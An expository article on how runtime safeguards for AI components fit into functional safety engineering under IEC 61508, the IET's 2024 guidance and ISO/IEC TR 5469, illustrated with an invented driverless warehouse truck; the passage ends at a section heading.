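# Where runtime safeguards for AI components belong in safety engineering: hazard analysis, specification, architecture, and verification and validation

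## Safety standards, hazards and runtime safeguards: the basic concepts

A runtime safeguard is a mechanism that monitors, limits, overrides or replaces the output of an AI component while a system is operating. An AI component is a system part whose behaviour comes from an AI model, usually one learned from data, such as the software a driverless truck uses to recognise people. The safeguard is often far simpler than the component it guards. For example, it may be a rule that slows the truck whenever anything stands close in front of it. Engineers built similar devices for boilers, presses and railway signals long before machine learning, and they have mature standards for doing so.

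Those standards divide the work into hazard analysis (systematically finding ways a system could cause harm and estimating the risk of each), requirements specification, architecture, and verification and validation. There is much less agreement on where a safeguard for an AI component belongs among these activities. Some documents treat it as a response to a hazard, some as part of the architecture with its own requirements, and some spread it over several activities. The choice determines who has to write requirements for the safeguard and who has to show that it works.

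### Hazards, safety functions and safe states

Most of the vocabulary comes from IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Standards for process plants, machinery and nuclear power build on it. IEC 61508 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". A hazardous event is an event that may result in harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a loaded truck poses a greater risk in a crowded hall than in an empty one, although the hazard is the same. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI in functional safety that engineers usually call TR 5469, adopts these definitions. The aim is tolerable risk, a level that people accept in a given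 context, rather than zero risk.

A safe state is a condition in which the equipment no longer endangers anyone. For a truck, this usually means standing still. Other equipment cannot be made safe so easily. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and some industrial plant needs protective actions that keep working, such as emergency cooling. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes these from actions that only isolate plant or cut its power.

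A safety function is meant to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event. An overview of the standard by IEC (2022) gives the example of a pressure vessel that might rupture, where a valve should open within two seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar. Hazard analysis determines this functionality. Risk assessment determines the function's required integrity, meaning how likely it must be to work when needed. In the example, the valve has to cut the risk by a factor of 150.

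Safety functions are not the first resort. IEC 61508 recognises an order of priority for reducing risk, which ISO/IEC sets out in three steps:

1. inherently safe design, which for a truck could mean routes that people never cross;
2. guards and protective devices;
3. information for users, such as warning signs and training.

Safety functions and runtime safeguards both belong to the second step. *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, calls functional safety "just one method of dealing with hazards" and gives primary importance to inherent safety through design. A team that starts by asking where to put its safeguard has therefore skipped the question of whether it could have designed the hazard out.

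### From hazard analysis to operation

IEC 61508 arranges the work as a lifecycle of sixteen phases. The team defines the concept and scope, then analyses the hazards and risks. From these it derives the overall safety requirements, which state the safety functions and the integrity each one needs. The next phase is allocation, in which the team decides which part of the system must meet each safety requirement. For the pressure vessel, engineers might allocate some of the risk reduction to an electronic shut-off and the rest to a spring-loaded relief valve with no electronics. They write detailed requirements for the electronic system and build it only after allocation. Installation, validation, operation and maintenance follow. For any later modification, the team returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects.

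IEC 61508 defines verification as confirmation, by examination and objective evidence, that a product fulfils its requirements. Validation is the same kind of confirmation for the requirements of "a specific intended use". *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, phrases verification as "have we built it right?" and validation as "have we built the right thing?" Testing that the valve opens within two seconds at 2.6 bar is verification. The valve could pass that test and still not protect the vessel if the vessel can burst at 2.4 bar, and finding that out is a matter for validation.

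Some evidence supports putting so much effort in before anyone builds anything. IEC cites an HSE study that traced 44% of 34 control-system incidents to the specification and another 15% to design and implementation. The sample is small and comes from chemical plant and machinery, but specification is also where AI components cause the most trouble.

The standard grades integrity in four safety integrity levels, or SILs, with SIL 4 the most demanding. Each level is a band of permitted failure rates, and the unit depends on how often the function has to act. HSE draws the line at once a year. A function that acts no more often than that works in low-demand mode, and its measure is the average probability that it fails dangerously when called upon. For a function that acts more often, or continuously, the measure is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Intertek (2026), a testing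 and certification company, reproduces the bands from the 2010 edition:

| Level | Low demand: probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | at least 10⁻⁵, below 10⁻⁴ | at least 10⁻⁹, below 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | at least 10⁻⁴, below 10⁻³ | at least 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | at least 10⁻³, below 10⁻² | at least 10⁻⁷, below 10⁻⁶ |
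| SIL 1 | at least 10⁻², below 10⁻¹ | at least 10⁻⁶, below 10⁻⁵ |

One dangerous failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous operation. A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor through logic to valve or brake, so a phrase like "SIL 2 software" is at best shorthand.

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but software does not wear out. Its dangerous failures are systematic, meaning they were built in, and in general nobody can assign them a probability. IEC 61508 therefore uses a convention that developers who have met all the standard's requirements for a safety function may claim its target failure rate. The IEC's 2025 draft of a new edition states this convention explicitly. For software, the claimed rate thus rests largely on trust in the prescribed way of working.

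### Where AI components strain the scheme

AI changes little at the start of the lifecycle. People near a truck need protection from it whether a neural network or a set of relays steers it, so the IET guidance recommends conventional methods for specifying what users need. The difficulty begins at allocation, when designers assign a safety-relevant function to an AI component.

Developers of conventional software write down what a function should do before they build it, whereas developers of a learned function specify it mostly through the examples they collect. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), an expert study from the US National Academies, concludes that such a specification "will always be incomplete" because nobody can collect data for every combination of inputs. For inputs between the examples, safety depends on the component behaving smoothly, and some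 learning algorithms give little assurance that it will.

Using a learned model also reduces traceability. Conventional specifications can miss cases too. The IET guidance gives the example of a rule that a vehicle shall not pass a red traffic light, which doesn't cover a broken light or a police officer waving traffic through. But engineers can trace a conventional system's behaviour to the rule that produced it and see which case they missed. A learned model may have formed internal rules that match no human description of the problem, in which case it is hard to identify the missing case or explain what the system did.

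That leaves testing, which for most purposes cannot show that a component meets a SIL band. If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. For the upper edge of SIL 2 in continuous use, 10⁻⁶ per hour, that comes to three million hours, or 342 years for one truck. A fleet of a hundred trucks would need almost three and a half years, and if the developers retrain the model in the meantime, they strictly speaking have to start again. Conventional software would need just as much testing, but its developers can rely instead on the convention about prescribed methods. Developers of AI components cannot easily do the same because, as the IET guidance notes, those methods do not comprehensively address the errors AI components make.

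The standard is changing only slightly. Voting on a third edition of its first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 2010 edition is still the published one. The 2025 IEC draft allows two of three classes of AI technology, one of them only if it also meets extra requirements in a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft provides no way for software in the remaining class to achieve a SIL, although SILs still apply to the hardware that runs it.

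Runtime safeguards are attractive because they seem to remove the need to prove that the AI component is safe. Engineers put a simple component next to it and prove that the simple component is safe instead.

### Kinds of runtime safeguard

The simplest kind of runtime safeguard is an output limiter, which passes the AI component's commands if they are within fixed bounds and clips or blocks them otherwise. According to the IET guidance, many systems are expected to need a "deterministic rule-based protective layer" of this sort. A monitor with a fallback goes further by checking whether the component's behaviour is acceptable and, when it is not, passing control to a recovery function, a simpler and trusted behaviour such as braking to a stop.

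Both of these monitor what the component does, whereas a detector of unfamiliar inputs monitors what goes into it. The detector raises an alarm when an input differs too much from the training data or when the system has left its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to operate. Such detectors are often learned models, and the National Academies study warns that they are never perfect. A network trained to tell known objects apart learns only the features it needs for that task, so a new object that differs in some other feature can pass as familiar.

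A redundant channel does the same job as the AI component by different means, and the system compares their outputs or takes a vote. Its value depends on the channels failing independently. Two networks trained on the same photographs may well miss the same pedestrian. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes the AI component and its safeguard fail together.

Finally, human approval holds back the component's decision until a person agrees to it. For process plants, HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten, or perhaps one in a hundred with exceptional care over alarms and training. The typical figure falls just short of SIL 1. These figures are for operators responding to plant events, and someone who approves an AI component's proposals all day may do better or worse.

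### A speed cap on a warehouse truck

In an invented example, a driverless truck carries pallets through a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second. An AI component recognises people in camera images, and the truck plans its path around them. A conventional laser scanner on the front measures the distance to the nearest object and caps the truck's speed at 0.5 metres per second when anything comes within 3.5 metres, regardless of the AI component's output. Because the scanner cannot tell a person from a pallet, it slows the truck more often than necessary, but it needs no training data. Real driverless trucks have their own standard, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023). The certification company TÜV Rheinland (2021) explains that, under this standard, the control system has to control speed safely and relies on the brakes and on the detection of people to do so.

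In the hazard analysis, the cap addresses the event in which the truck hits a person at full speed because the AI component failed to recognise them. The analysts also have to consider the hazards that the cap might cause. A truck that slows abruptly can shed its load, or another truck can run into it from behind. The analysts should also estimate coverage, the share of the AI component's unsafe outputs that the safeguard can detect in principle. For example, a scanner that sweeps a single plane near the floor will miss a person leaning out of a rack at chest height.

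The specification turns the cap into numbers. With half a second to react and brakes that take off 1 metre per second every second, the truck covers about 2.9 metres while slowing from 2 to 0.5 metres per second, which is how the engineers arrive at 3.5 metres with a little to spare. They also need an integrity target. The scanner acts many times a day, and Omron's *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, which reproduces IEC text, lists speed control of machinery as an example of continuous mode, so the target comes from the per-hour column of the table. (Truck makers mostly use "performance levels", the machinery standards' counterpart to SILs.)

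The architecture determines what the cap is connected to. If the scanner acts directly on the motor drive, a fault in the AI component cannot affect the cap. But if the designers let the AI component shrink the scanner's field so that the truck can get through narrow aisles, the cap depends on the component whose faults it is meant to guard against. A shared power supply, or dust that blocks both the camera and the scanner, would also undermine the cap's independence, but less visibly. Designers also allocate the safety requirement at this stage. The people detector needs its own integrity claim if it shares the requirement with the cap, but not if the cap carries the whole requirement.

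To verify the cap, a test engineer stands a dummy in the aisle, drives the truck at it and measures the speed. The truck slows to 0.5 metres per second after 2.9 metres, so the cap meets its specification. Validation tests whether the cap protects people in the warehouse under normal use, when they may be walking towards the truck. Someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second meets the truck about one second after the scanner first detects them, while the truck is still moving at roughly 1.5 metres per second, so the cap fails to protect them.

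If the company records the cap only as a mitigation in the hazard analysis, nobody has to specify a distance or a speed, so the test engineer has nothing to measure. If it treats the scanner purely as architecture and buys a certified one, the certificate covers how often the scanner fails but not the mistake about people walking, which remains when the scanner goes into service.

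## The IET guidance of 2024: safeguarding divided among three pillars

A company that makes a single engineering activity responsible for its truck's speed cap is likely to miss something that another activity would have caught. One remedy is to share the responsibility among several activities. The Institution of Engineering and Technology, the British professional body behind the guidance quoted above, did this in 2024 when it organised the subject under ten "pillars of assurance" and divided safeguards among three of them.

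### Authorship and standing

The IET's Engineering Safety Policy Panel set up a working group of volunteers from industry and government. The IET guidance credits seventeen people, including engineers from Arup, IBM and Thales, and former inspectors from Britain's nuclear and workplace safety regulators. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), a government research body, funded the work and supplied two of the seventeen. The IET says the guidance is for senior managers who are not specialists.

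The guidance is voluntary. The working group offers it as a complement to IEC 61508 and warns that following it alone may not be enough to comply with the law. Alec Banks of Dstl, one of the contributors, says in Lenton's *Safe use of AI on the edge* that the group did not set out to write a formal "rule book". *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for the nuclear regulator, lists the guidance among technical reports rather than standards. When engineers commented on an earlier leaflet in the IET's online discussion of AI and functional safety, a member of the group replied that the pillars set out questions and that ISO/IEC TR 5469 is an attempt to answer them.

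It is therefore fairer to judge the guidance by whether it includes the right questions about safeguards where a manager will find them than by whether it provides failure rates or design rules.

The standards related to the IET guidance have changed little since 2024. The working group expected ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, in 2026, but its third part was still a committee draft in April of that year. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third edition of IEC 61508.

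### Ten pillars, with architecture in half of one

The pillars are hazard analysis and risk assessment; specification and architecture; data; machine learning; verification, validation and assurance; security; algorithmic behaviour; human factors; maintenance and operation; and legal and ethical considerations. Together they support an assurance case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each pillar has its own chapter, which ends with a list of points to consider. The working group expects that solving a problem under one pillar may sometimes weaken the argument under another.

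Section 1.5 of the IET guidance states that "system safety architecture is not in itself a pillar for safety risks", although one pillar has architecture in its name. The guidance says it covers defensive architecture and AI safeguarding under the pillars of hazard analysis, specification and architecture, and verification and validation (V and V). Defensive architecture here means surrounding a component with conventional safety measures in case its output is wrong, which engineers have long done with components that contain no AI. The guidance assigns these two topics to the three pillars "respectively", so it's hard to tell which topic belongs under which pillar. It gives no reason for this arrangement.

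The division was new in 2024. In the guidance's two-page forerunner, IET's *Artificial intelligence and functional safety*, the corresponding pillar was called "Specification", and the only hint of a safeguard was a remark under V and V that some approaches set safety boundaries for the AI to operate within. IET has not been consistent since then. Its blog post introducing the full guidance refers readers concerned about matters such as AI safeguarding to the pillars on human factors, maintenance, and V and V, but only V and V is also on the list in Section 1.5.

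### Hazard analysis: the safety jacket

Most of the guidance's material on safeguards is in the hazard analysis chapter. Analysts should use guidewords such as "none", "too late" and "other than" to identify how each function could deviate from what they intended. They should then consider failures specific to learned components, such as a shift between the training data and the inputs in service. For the warehouse truck, "none" would mean that the people detector never reports a person, and "too late" that it reports one only when the truck is a metre away. In both cases, analysts would ask what else would stop the truck.

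In Section 2.4, "AI safeguarding", the IET expects most systems to need "an overall layer of governance and safeguarding", which it compares to a safety jacket. The layer protects against unexpected behaviour caused by mistakes in development or changes during operation. In many cases it will include deterministic rules that keep the AI component within safe limits. The IET's example is an AI assistant that approves things automatically but may not approve safety-related activities without human oversight. The layer can also include regular audits of the model.

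These measures share a purpose but little else. A rule that blocks an output acts immediately every time, and an engineer can bench-test it. An audit might happen twice a year, and it can't protect anyone at the moment the model fails. Whoever writes requirements for either has to separate them again first.

The approval example also raises the problem of deciding which cases need approval. In IET's *Six Honest Serving Men of AI Functional Safety*, Russell Bee, another contributor, describes a similar case in which an AI agent approves permits or work orders for safety-critical equipment. A rule that a person must sign every safety-critical permit is simple and deterministic, but the system first has to identify those permits. If the agent sorts them, the safeguard depends on the component it is supposed to guard. If the system uses an equipment register instead, the safeguard depends on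 whoever keeps the register up to date. The four sentences of Section 2.4 do not cover who decides which permits are safety-critical.

The list at the end of the chapter contains the firmest demand, which is for a mechanism "to ensure the output cannot exceed the safe boundary of the operation". The IET working group argues that people struggle to understand why an AI component behaves as it does, so something else has to limit what it can do. This argument is good as far as it goes, because engineers can clip an output without understanding the model that produced it.

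They do need to know where the boundary lies, though, which can be hard. Adelard thinks that showing every permitted output is safe is feasible only when the range of outputs is simple or something physical confines the system. Its example is an AI component that tunes control parameters within preset ranges. Even there, engineers have to show that all combinations within the ranges are safe. A truck may be safe at 2 metres per second and safe in a tight turn, but shed its load if it does both at once. Adelard adds that a random number generator would be just as safe behind such bounds. Bounds can therefore make the risk tolerable without giving any reason to use the AI component.

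The chapter also warns that an AI component can increase the number of demands on a conventional safety system, and with them the opportunities for that system to respond wrongly. Suppose a plant with a conventional controller needs its safety system to act once in ten years, and the safety system fails on one demand in a hundred. An accident then happens about once in a thousand years. If an AI component replaces the controller and the safety system has to act once a year, an accident happens about once in a hundred years, even though the safety system is unchanged. If demands are more frequent than that, the safety system is also no longer operating in low-demand mode.

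Whether a safeguard is adequate depends partly on how badly the AI component behaves. This dependence is the best argument in the guidance for putting safeguards under hazard analysis, where analysts have to examine the component and the safeguard together. Designers who treated the safeguard as self-contained could easily miss the dependence.

### Specification and architecture: guards and interlocks

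The IET working group concedes that the methods in existing standards do not fully cover the errors AI components make, and in Section 3.2 it proposes constraining the component's effect on the system through physical guarding, interlocking schemes and "other engineering measures". An interlock prevents an action unless some condition holds. For example, it may cut power to a robot arm while the gate to its cage is open. Earlier in the guidance, the group suggests that when a guard separates people from a machine, the benefits of AI may well outweigh an occasional wrong decision.

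The chapter on algorithmic behaviour gives a deeper reason for using constraints. Engineers derive a conventional protective algorithm from the ways a system can become dangerous, so they can trace it back to a hazard. The group argues that a learned algorithm has no such link, because nobody could allow the dangerous state to occur in normal use. Safe behaviour then has to come indirectly, from limits that the system must never breach. This argument is somewhat overstated, since the guidance's own data chapter recommends simulated data for rare conditions, and developers can simulate collisions. But a model trained on simulated collisions still contains no rule that an engineer could trace to a hazard, so the case for external limits still holds.

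Section 3.2 also describes how engineers divide safety functions among the parts of a conventional system. They may use several hardware platforms to provide diversity and redundancy and to separate functions of different criticality. They add diagnostics to detect faults in the main safety functions. They keep everything traceable so that they can evaluate the layers of protection against the required SIL and check that no part interferes with the others.

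With small changes, this would work as a specification for a safeguard around an AI component, but the group doesn't make those changes. It notes that tracing AI components to the top-level requirements "may not be straightforward" and moves on to behavioural uncertainty. There it asks for "appropriate measures" to manage failure conditions that could lead to a hazard, which is the closest the chapter comes to an instruction to specify a safeguard.

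The list at the end of the chapter is more disappointing because it omits guards, interlocks and independence. Its five points cover deriving user needs from hazards instead of from the available data, letting requirements drive data collection, dealing with behavioural uncertainty, stating the context of operation, and avoiding over-training. Managers who work from these lists will learn from the hazard analysis chapter that they need a boundary, but the list in the architecture chapter will not help them build one.

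### Verification and validation: a last resort that saves work

In Section 6.2 the IET working group admits that there is no agreed good practice for verifying AI in safety-related systems. It passes on a three-stage approach, which it attributes to ISO/IEC TR 5469:

1. Apply existing functional safety standards wherever possible, since much of an AI system is conventional technology.
2. Where that fails, identify principles equivalent to those behind the standards, and justify the equivalence in the safety argument.
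3. Where that fails too, restrict the AI to areas that do not affect safety, which may mean applying AI safeguarding or human oversight.

In the hazard analysis chapter, many systems need a protective layer whatever else their developers do, but in the V and V chapter the layer is a last resort for developers who have failed to justify the AI component in any other way. A team following the hazard analysis chapter would budget for a safeguard from the start, while one following the V and V chapter might spend two years trying to justify the model and add a safeguard only when that fails, by which time the architecture is hard to change.

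A truck that steers itself through a hall full of people is not obviously in one of the "areas that do not affect safety". The speed cap is supposed to put the truck there by taking over the whole safety requirement, but it can do this only for dangers that the scanner can detect. The safety of the person leaning out of a rack above the scanner's plane still depends on the AI component, so it would be wrong to call that component non-safety-related.

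A team normally has to verify and validate a system again before introducing any change, including newly learned behaviour. In the list at the end of the chapter, IET suggests that for lower-risk applications, a separate safeguarding system that keeps the AI within safe boundaries might reduce this rework, because evidence about the safeguard stays valid when somebody retrains the model. This could avoid a lot of testing, since SIL 2 could take 342 truck-years without failure.

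The group hedges the suggestion heavily and doesn't say how much work a team may save. Its warning about demands suggests one limit. If the retrained detector misses twice as many people as the old one, the cap has to protect twice as many, and the accident rate doubles even though every test of the cap remains valid. A team would at least have to check the new model's error rate before skipping the rest of the work.

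The same list requires that AI "cannot interfere with systems providing the primary protection", and that teams analyse the boundaries between systems and any overlaps. This is the guidance's clearest statement about independence, but it appears in the V and V chapter rather than the one on architecture. A team could still act on it early, because V and V runs through the whole of development, according to the guidance. If engineers discover only in final testing that the AI component can alter the scanner's settings, they will have to redesign the truck. Independence can also be lost without any interference by the AI component, for example when dust blinds both the camera and the scanner.

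### Three references to a missing description

Three passages in the IET guidance direct readers who want more detail to Section 3.4. In Section 2.6, the working group refers to "the AI 'safeguarding' outlined in Section 3.4" and mentions diagnostics and watchdogs, which are timers that raise the alarm when a computer stops responding. The same reference appears in Section 3.2, after the guards and interlocks, and in Section 6.2, where the guidance covers the last resort.

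Section 3.4, the summary of the specification and architecture chapter, has two paragraphs on writing requirements, and neither mentions safeguards. Section 2.4 is the one titled "AI safeguarding", but redirecting the references there would only partly help, because it does not mention diagnostics, watchdogs, guards or interlocks. IET's web page for the publication mentions no later edition or correction.

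The guidance does not compare these devices, but a team needs to know which failures each one covers. A watchdog detects that the people detector has frozen, but not that it is reporting with high confidence that an aisle is empty when someone is standing in it. An output limit does not protect against a frozen detector unless missing output triggers a stop.

### The truck's speed cap under the guidance

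One way to judge the division is to imagine a team that designs the truck's speed cap with only this guidance to hand.

| Decision about the cap | Where the guidance raises it | What the team would find |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to have one | Hazard analysis | A demand for a mechanism that enforces a safe boundary |
| A limit of 0.5 metres per second within 3.5 metres | Nowhere directly | No method for setting a boundary |
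| How reliably it must work | Specification and architecture | A general account of SILs, which it does not apply to safeguards |
| Keeping the AI component away from the scanner's settings | V and V | A demand that AI not interfere with primary protection |
| Dust or a power fault that disables camera and scanner together | Specification and architecture | Diversity and segregation, as features of conventional systems |
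| What happens after a problem appears | Security, algorithmic behaviour, human factors | Three separate pieces of advice |
| Retesting after the detector changes | V and V | Possibly less work, in lower-risk applications |

The team would do better than one that treated the cap as just an entry in a hazard log. It would ask how the AI component affects the demand on the cap, and it would catch the shortcut of letting that component shrink the scanner's field. Spreading safeguards over several activities does give analysts, designers and testers a reason to think about them.

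The row on what happens next shows a drawback of this division, because IET's advice on it falls outside the three pillars that are supposed to cover safeguarding. Under security, IET recommends a fail-safe action when data are anomalous or conflicting. Under algorithmic behaviour, it expects the algorithm itself to bring the system into a safe state, which is questionable because the algorithm may have caused the problem. Under human factors, it says designers should define when control passes to an operator and make sure the operator has time to act. Adelard, by contrast, discusses monitors and recovery together and treats a recovery strategy as a necessary part of any monitor. It expects that control will usually pass to a person, because conventional equipment can rarely do the AI component's job.

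The best defence of the guidance is that IEC 61508 already provides what is missing. A rule-based speed cap contains no AI, so engineers can treat it as an ordinary safety function, with a specification, a SIL and a validation plan. The standard also covers independence in more depth than a guide for managers could, and IEC is adding requirements on diagnostic functions and common-cause failures to the second part of the new edition. But the guidance never explicitly says that the safeguard should go through this process. An experienced functional safety engineer will assume it should, but a non-specialist senior manager may not, and could reasonably take "safety jacket" to mean something added at the end.

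The guidance also calls safeguarding "an overall layer" but gives architecture no pillar. These choices are in tension, though not necessarily contradictory, since the pillars organise the work of assurance and a layer is part of a system. This would resolve the tension better if every pillar were an activity, like hazard analysis. But the data, machine learning and algorithmic behaviour pillars are about the AI component, and each lists things to get right. The AI component therefore has three pillars, while the layer that is supposed to make up for the fact that nobody can fully verify it has no pillar of its own.

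## ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor: supervision as a risk-reduction measure

TR 5469 contains much of the description missing from the IET guidance, and it is the technical report from which the IET group took its three-stage approach to verification. ISO/IEC published it in January 2024, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical edition. TR 5469 puts safeguards under "control and mitigation measures", in a clause separate from the one on V and V. It also has a scheme for grading how closely an AI component is involved in safety, which lets a team see what it would gain from a safeguard.

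### Which part is the safety-related system

TR 5469 covers three situations:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a neural network that decides when a truck must stop;
- a safety function without AI that guards AI-controlled equipment, such as the laser scanner that caps the truck's speed;
- AI as a tool for developing safety functions, such as a model that drafts the scanner's software.

When a conventional safety function guards AI-controlled equipment, the guard is the safety-related system and the AI component is not. This follows from a definition that ISO/IEC adopted from IEC 61508. A safety-related system is a "designated system" that performs the safety functions needed to reach or keep a safe state, and that must achieve the necessary integrity, alone or with other measures. The truck's designers have designated the scanner and given it an integrity target. The people detector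 has no designation or target, so it is part of the truck's ordinary control system, even though an error in it could send the truck towards somebody.

The team then has to show integrity only for the scanner. But the scanner misses a person leaning out of a rack. To protect that person, the team has to either add another conventional device or designate the people detector too, which puts AI inside a safety function.

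An annex to TR 5469 gives a warehouse example in which AI is part of a safety function. A mobile platform carries materials, and its designers have isolated the navigation and task software from a "safety domain" with an emergency stop, a speed limit and a protective stop. For the protective stop, a neural network turns camera images into a depth image, the system builds a 3D view from it, and the motor stops if something is too close. The isolation protects the stop from faults in the navigation software but not from errors in the depth network, so the team has to justify that network as part of a safety function. A team that adds a separate safety layer must still prove that AI is safe unless the layer itself works without AI.

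### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 grades an AI component on two scales. The technology class depends on whether developers have suitable methods for it:

- Class I: they can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
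- Class III: they cannot use existing standards and know of no methods that would fill the gap.

One component can contain elements of different classes. The software libraries that run a neural network can be class I, while the learned model is more likely class II or III. A simple linear model whose parameters an engineer set by hand can be class I throughout.

Placing a component in class II rather than class III looks easy to justify on paper. TR 5469 puts the warehouse platform's depth network in class II because developers can find methods for each property they want, such as robustness. Finding a method is much less work than showing that the network meets the criteria. The worked analysis covers one property at one stage, and its criteria include "pixel level KPIs" (performance indicators) with no thresholds.

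The other scale is the usage level, which depends on what the AI component does. The right-hand column applies the levels to the invented truck.

| Level | Role of the AI technology | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, without automated decisions | A model that reports dirt on the scanner |
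| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that generates the scanner's stopping logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, without automated decisions | A model that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A people detector whose errors make the cap act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and control of its behaviour | A model on a separate computer that schedules battery charging |

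For class I, developers apply existing standards at every level. For class II, they need "an appropriate set of requirements" at every level from A1 to C, and for class III no such set is known at those levels. At level D they can use any class, because the risk-reduction concepts of existing standards are enough. Only level D allows a model to keep learning in service.

A safeguard can therefore change what a team has to prove. Suppose the truck's developers first rely on the people detector to trigger the stop, which is level A1. They then add the scanner and allocate the whole safety requirement to it, so the detector is no longer part of the safety function. The detector doesn't automatically drop to level D, because it matches TR 5469's example for level C, an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. The IET group warned about the same dependence. If the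 detector is class III, the team still has no accepted way to use it.

The team could argue for level D if it designed the cap on the assumption that the detector might be wrong at any moment, so that the cap's integrity target didn't rely on the detector being right most of the time. TR 5469 doesn't discuss this argument, but it mentions a "sandbox" or a "hypervisor" as ways to keep AI software from affecting safety software. These prevent interference inside a computer, but they don't stop an AI component from driving a truck at people more often.

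It is also unclear how much easier level C is to meet than A1 for a class II component. The table uses the same phrase about appropriate requirements for both, and a footnote leaves developers to work out each level's requirements from the rest of the document. ISO/IEC presents the scheme as an example, so a developer who claims a level is making an argument rather than reporting a test result.

### Three architectural options

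Clause 10 of TR 5469 opens by preferring an architecture that tolerates failure to one that relies only on improving the AI. Clause 10.2 then offers three options, which developers can combine or use singly:

1. a back-up function without AI, which takes over when a detection mechanism finds something wrong;
2. a supervision function that keeps behaviour within safe limits;
3. redundant AI components whose outputs the system votes on or aggregates.

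*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), a presentation of the draft, reserved redundancy for cases where developers have neither a back-up nor known limits. The published text lists redundancy as just another option. The earlier ranking seems wiser, because a vote between learned components is harder to trust than a back-up or a known limit.

#### Detection and switching

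The back-up may be another controller or a fail-safe action such as cutting the power. A monitor, which can track the AI component's inputs, outputs or internal state, activates the back-up.

Simple bounds on input values rarely detect unfamiliar inputs. A camera image can have every pixel within its normal range and still show something absent from the network's training data. An output monitor compares the result with a known boundary or with another model's output, so it can also catch errors on familiar inputs. Internal signals such as the network's confidence add little overhead, but TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving wrong outputs with high confidence.

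The monitor also has to act early enough for the system to reach a safe state after the switch, because moving equipment has inertia. If the truck's monitor doesn't act until somebody is half a metre away, the truck won't stop in time, however good the back-up is. Developers may build the monitor with AI, but they must then justify its independence from the component it monitors.

#### Supervision within safe limits

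The truck's speed cap is a supervision function, which TR 5469 also calls a safety cage. Developers determine a safe subset of the possible actions and restrict the AI component to it. Simple limits can be so restrictive that the component behaves like the limiter, which leaves little reason to use AI. The cap has this problem to some extent, since it holds the truck to 0.5 metres per second at 3 metres from a stationary pallet.

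For systems with inertia, TR 5469 suggests barrier functions, a method from control theory in which the limit depends on the state of the system. For a truck at speed v and distance d from a stationary object, with reaction time τ and braking deceleration b, a suitable margin is

h = d − vτ − v²/(2b).

The second term is the distance the truck covers before it starts to brake, and the third is its braking distance. The supervisor permits any command while h is positive and brakes when h falls to zero. A truck that starts with a positive margin therefore always stops before it reaches the object, whatever the AI component commands. With the earlier figures of a half-second delay and a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the truck needs 3 metres to stop from full speed but only 1 metre from half speed, so it can approach the pallet much faster than the fixed cap allows.

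The guarantee holds only for the conditions in the formula. At full speed, the truck takes 2.5 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 4 metres in that time, so the truck must start braking 7 metres away to be stationary when they meet. A wet floor that weakens the brakes increases the distance further. Barrier functions make the limit less conservative, but engineers still have to predict how people will move and how floor conditions will affect braking.

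#### Redundancy with diversity

Several networks can vote, or the system can combine weak classifiers into a stronger one. To keep these components from failing together, TR 5469 recommends diversity in the teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors, hardware and the AI technology itself. It does not specify how to measure whether the components are different enough.

TR 5469's own discussion of adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, provides evidence against relying on this option. These inputs generally carry over from one model architecture to another, and diversification does not always protect against them. Two networks from different teams may therefore share a weakness that neither team knows about. TR 5469 suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common-cause failures, but engineers can only simulate the causes they have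 thought of.

### Why mitigation has its own clause

Clause 9, on verification and validation, mainly covers how to design the learned model's data sets, how to test the model and how far to trust simulation. It also contains a good reason for keeping safeguards outside the model, although TR 5469 doesn't present it as one. In conventional software, engineers map each risk to one or more mitigations and usually design these not to interfere with each other, which lets them test each one separately. If developers instead try to reduce a risk by adding training data, they can't be sure what effect the data had, and data they add later for a different risk may undo it. The truck's team can install a speed cap and test it separately, without changing the detector.

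The two clauses are linked. Under the heading of limited data, clause 9 suggests that developers who can't test a model adequately should change the design so that the model no longer influences the risk, "effectively converting to Usage Level C". This resembles the IET's last resort, except that the next clause describes how to build such a design, which the IET doesn't.

This separation leaves a gap in the guidance on validating safeguards. Clause 10 explains how monitors and limits work but says little about how to validate them, and clause 9 recommends testing the complete system but gives no procedure for measuring a safeguard's coverage.

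### A hydrogen predictor outside the safety function

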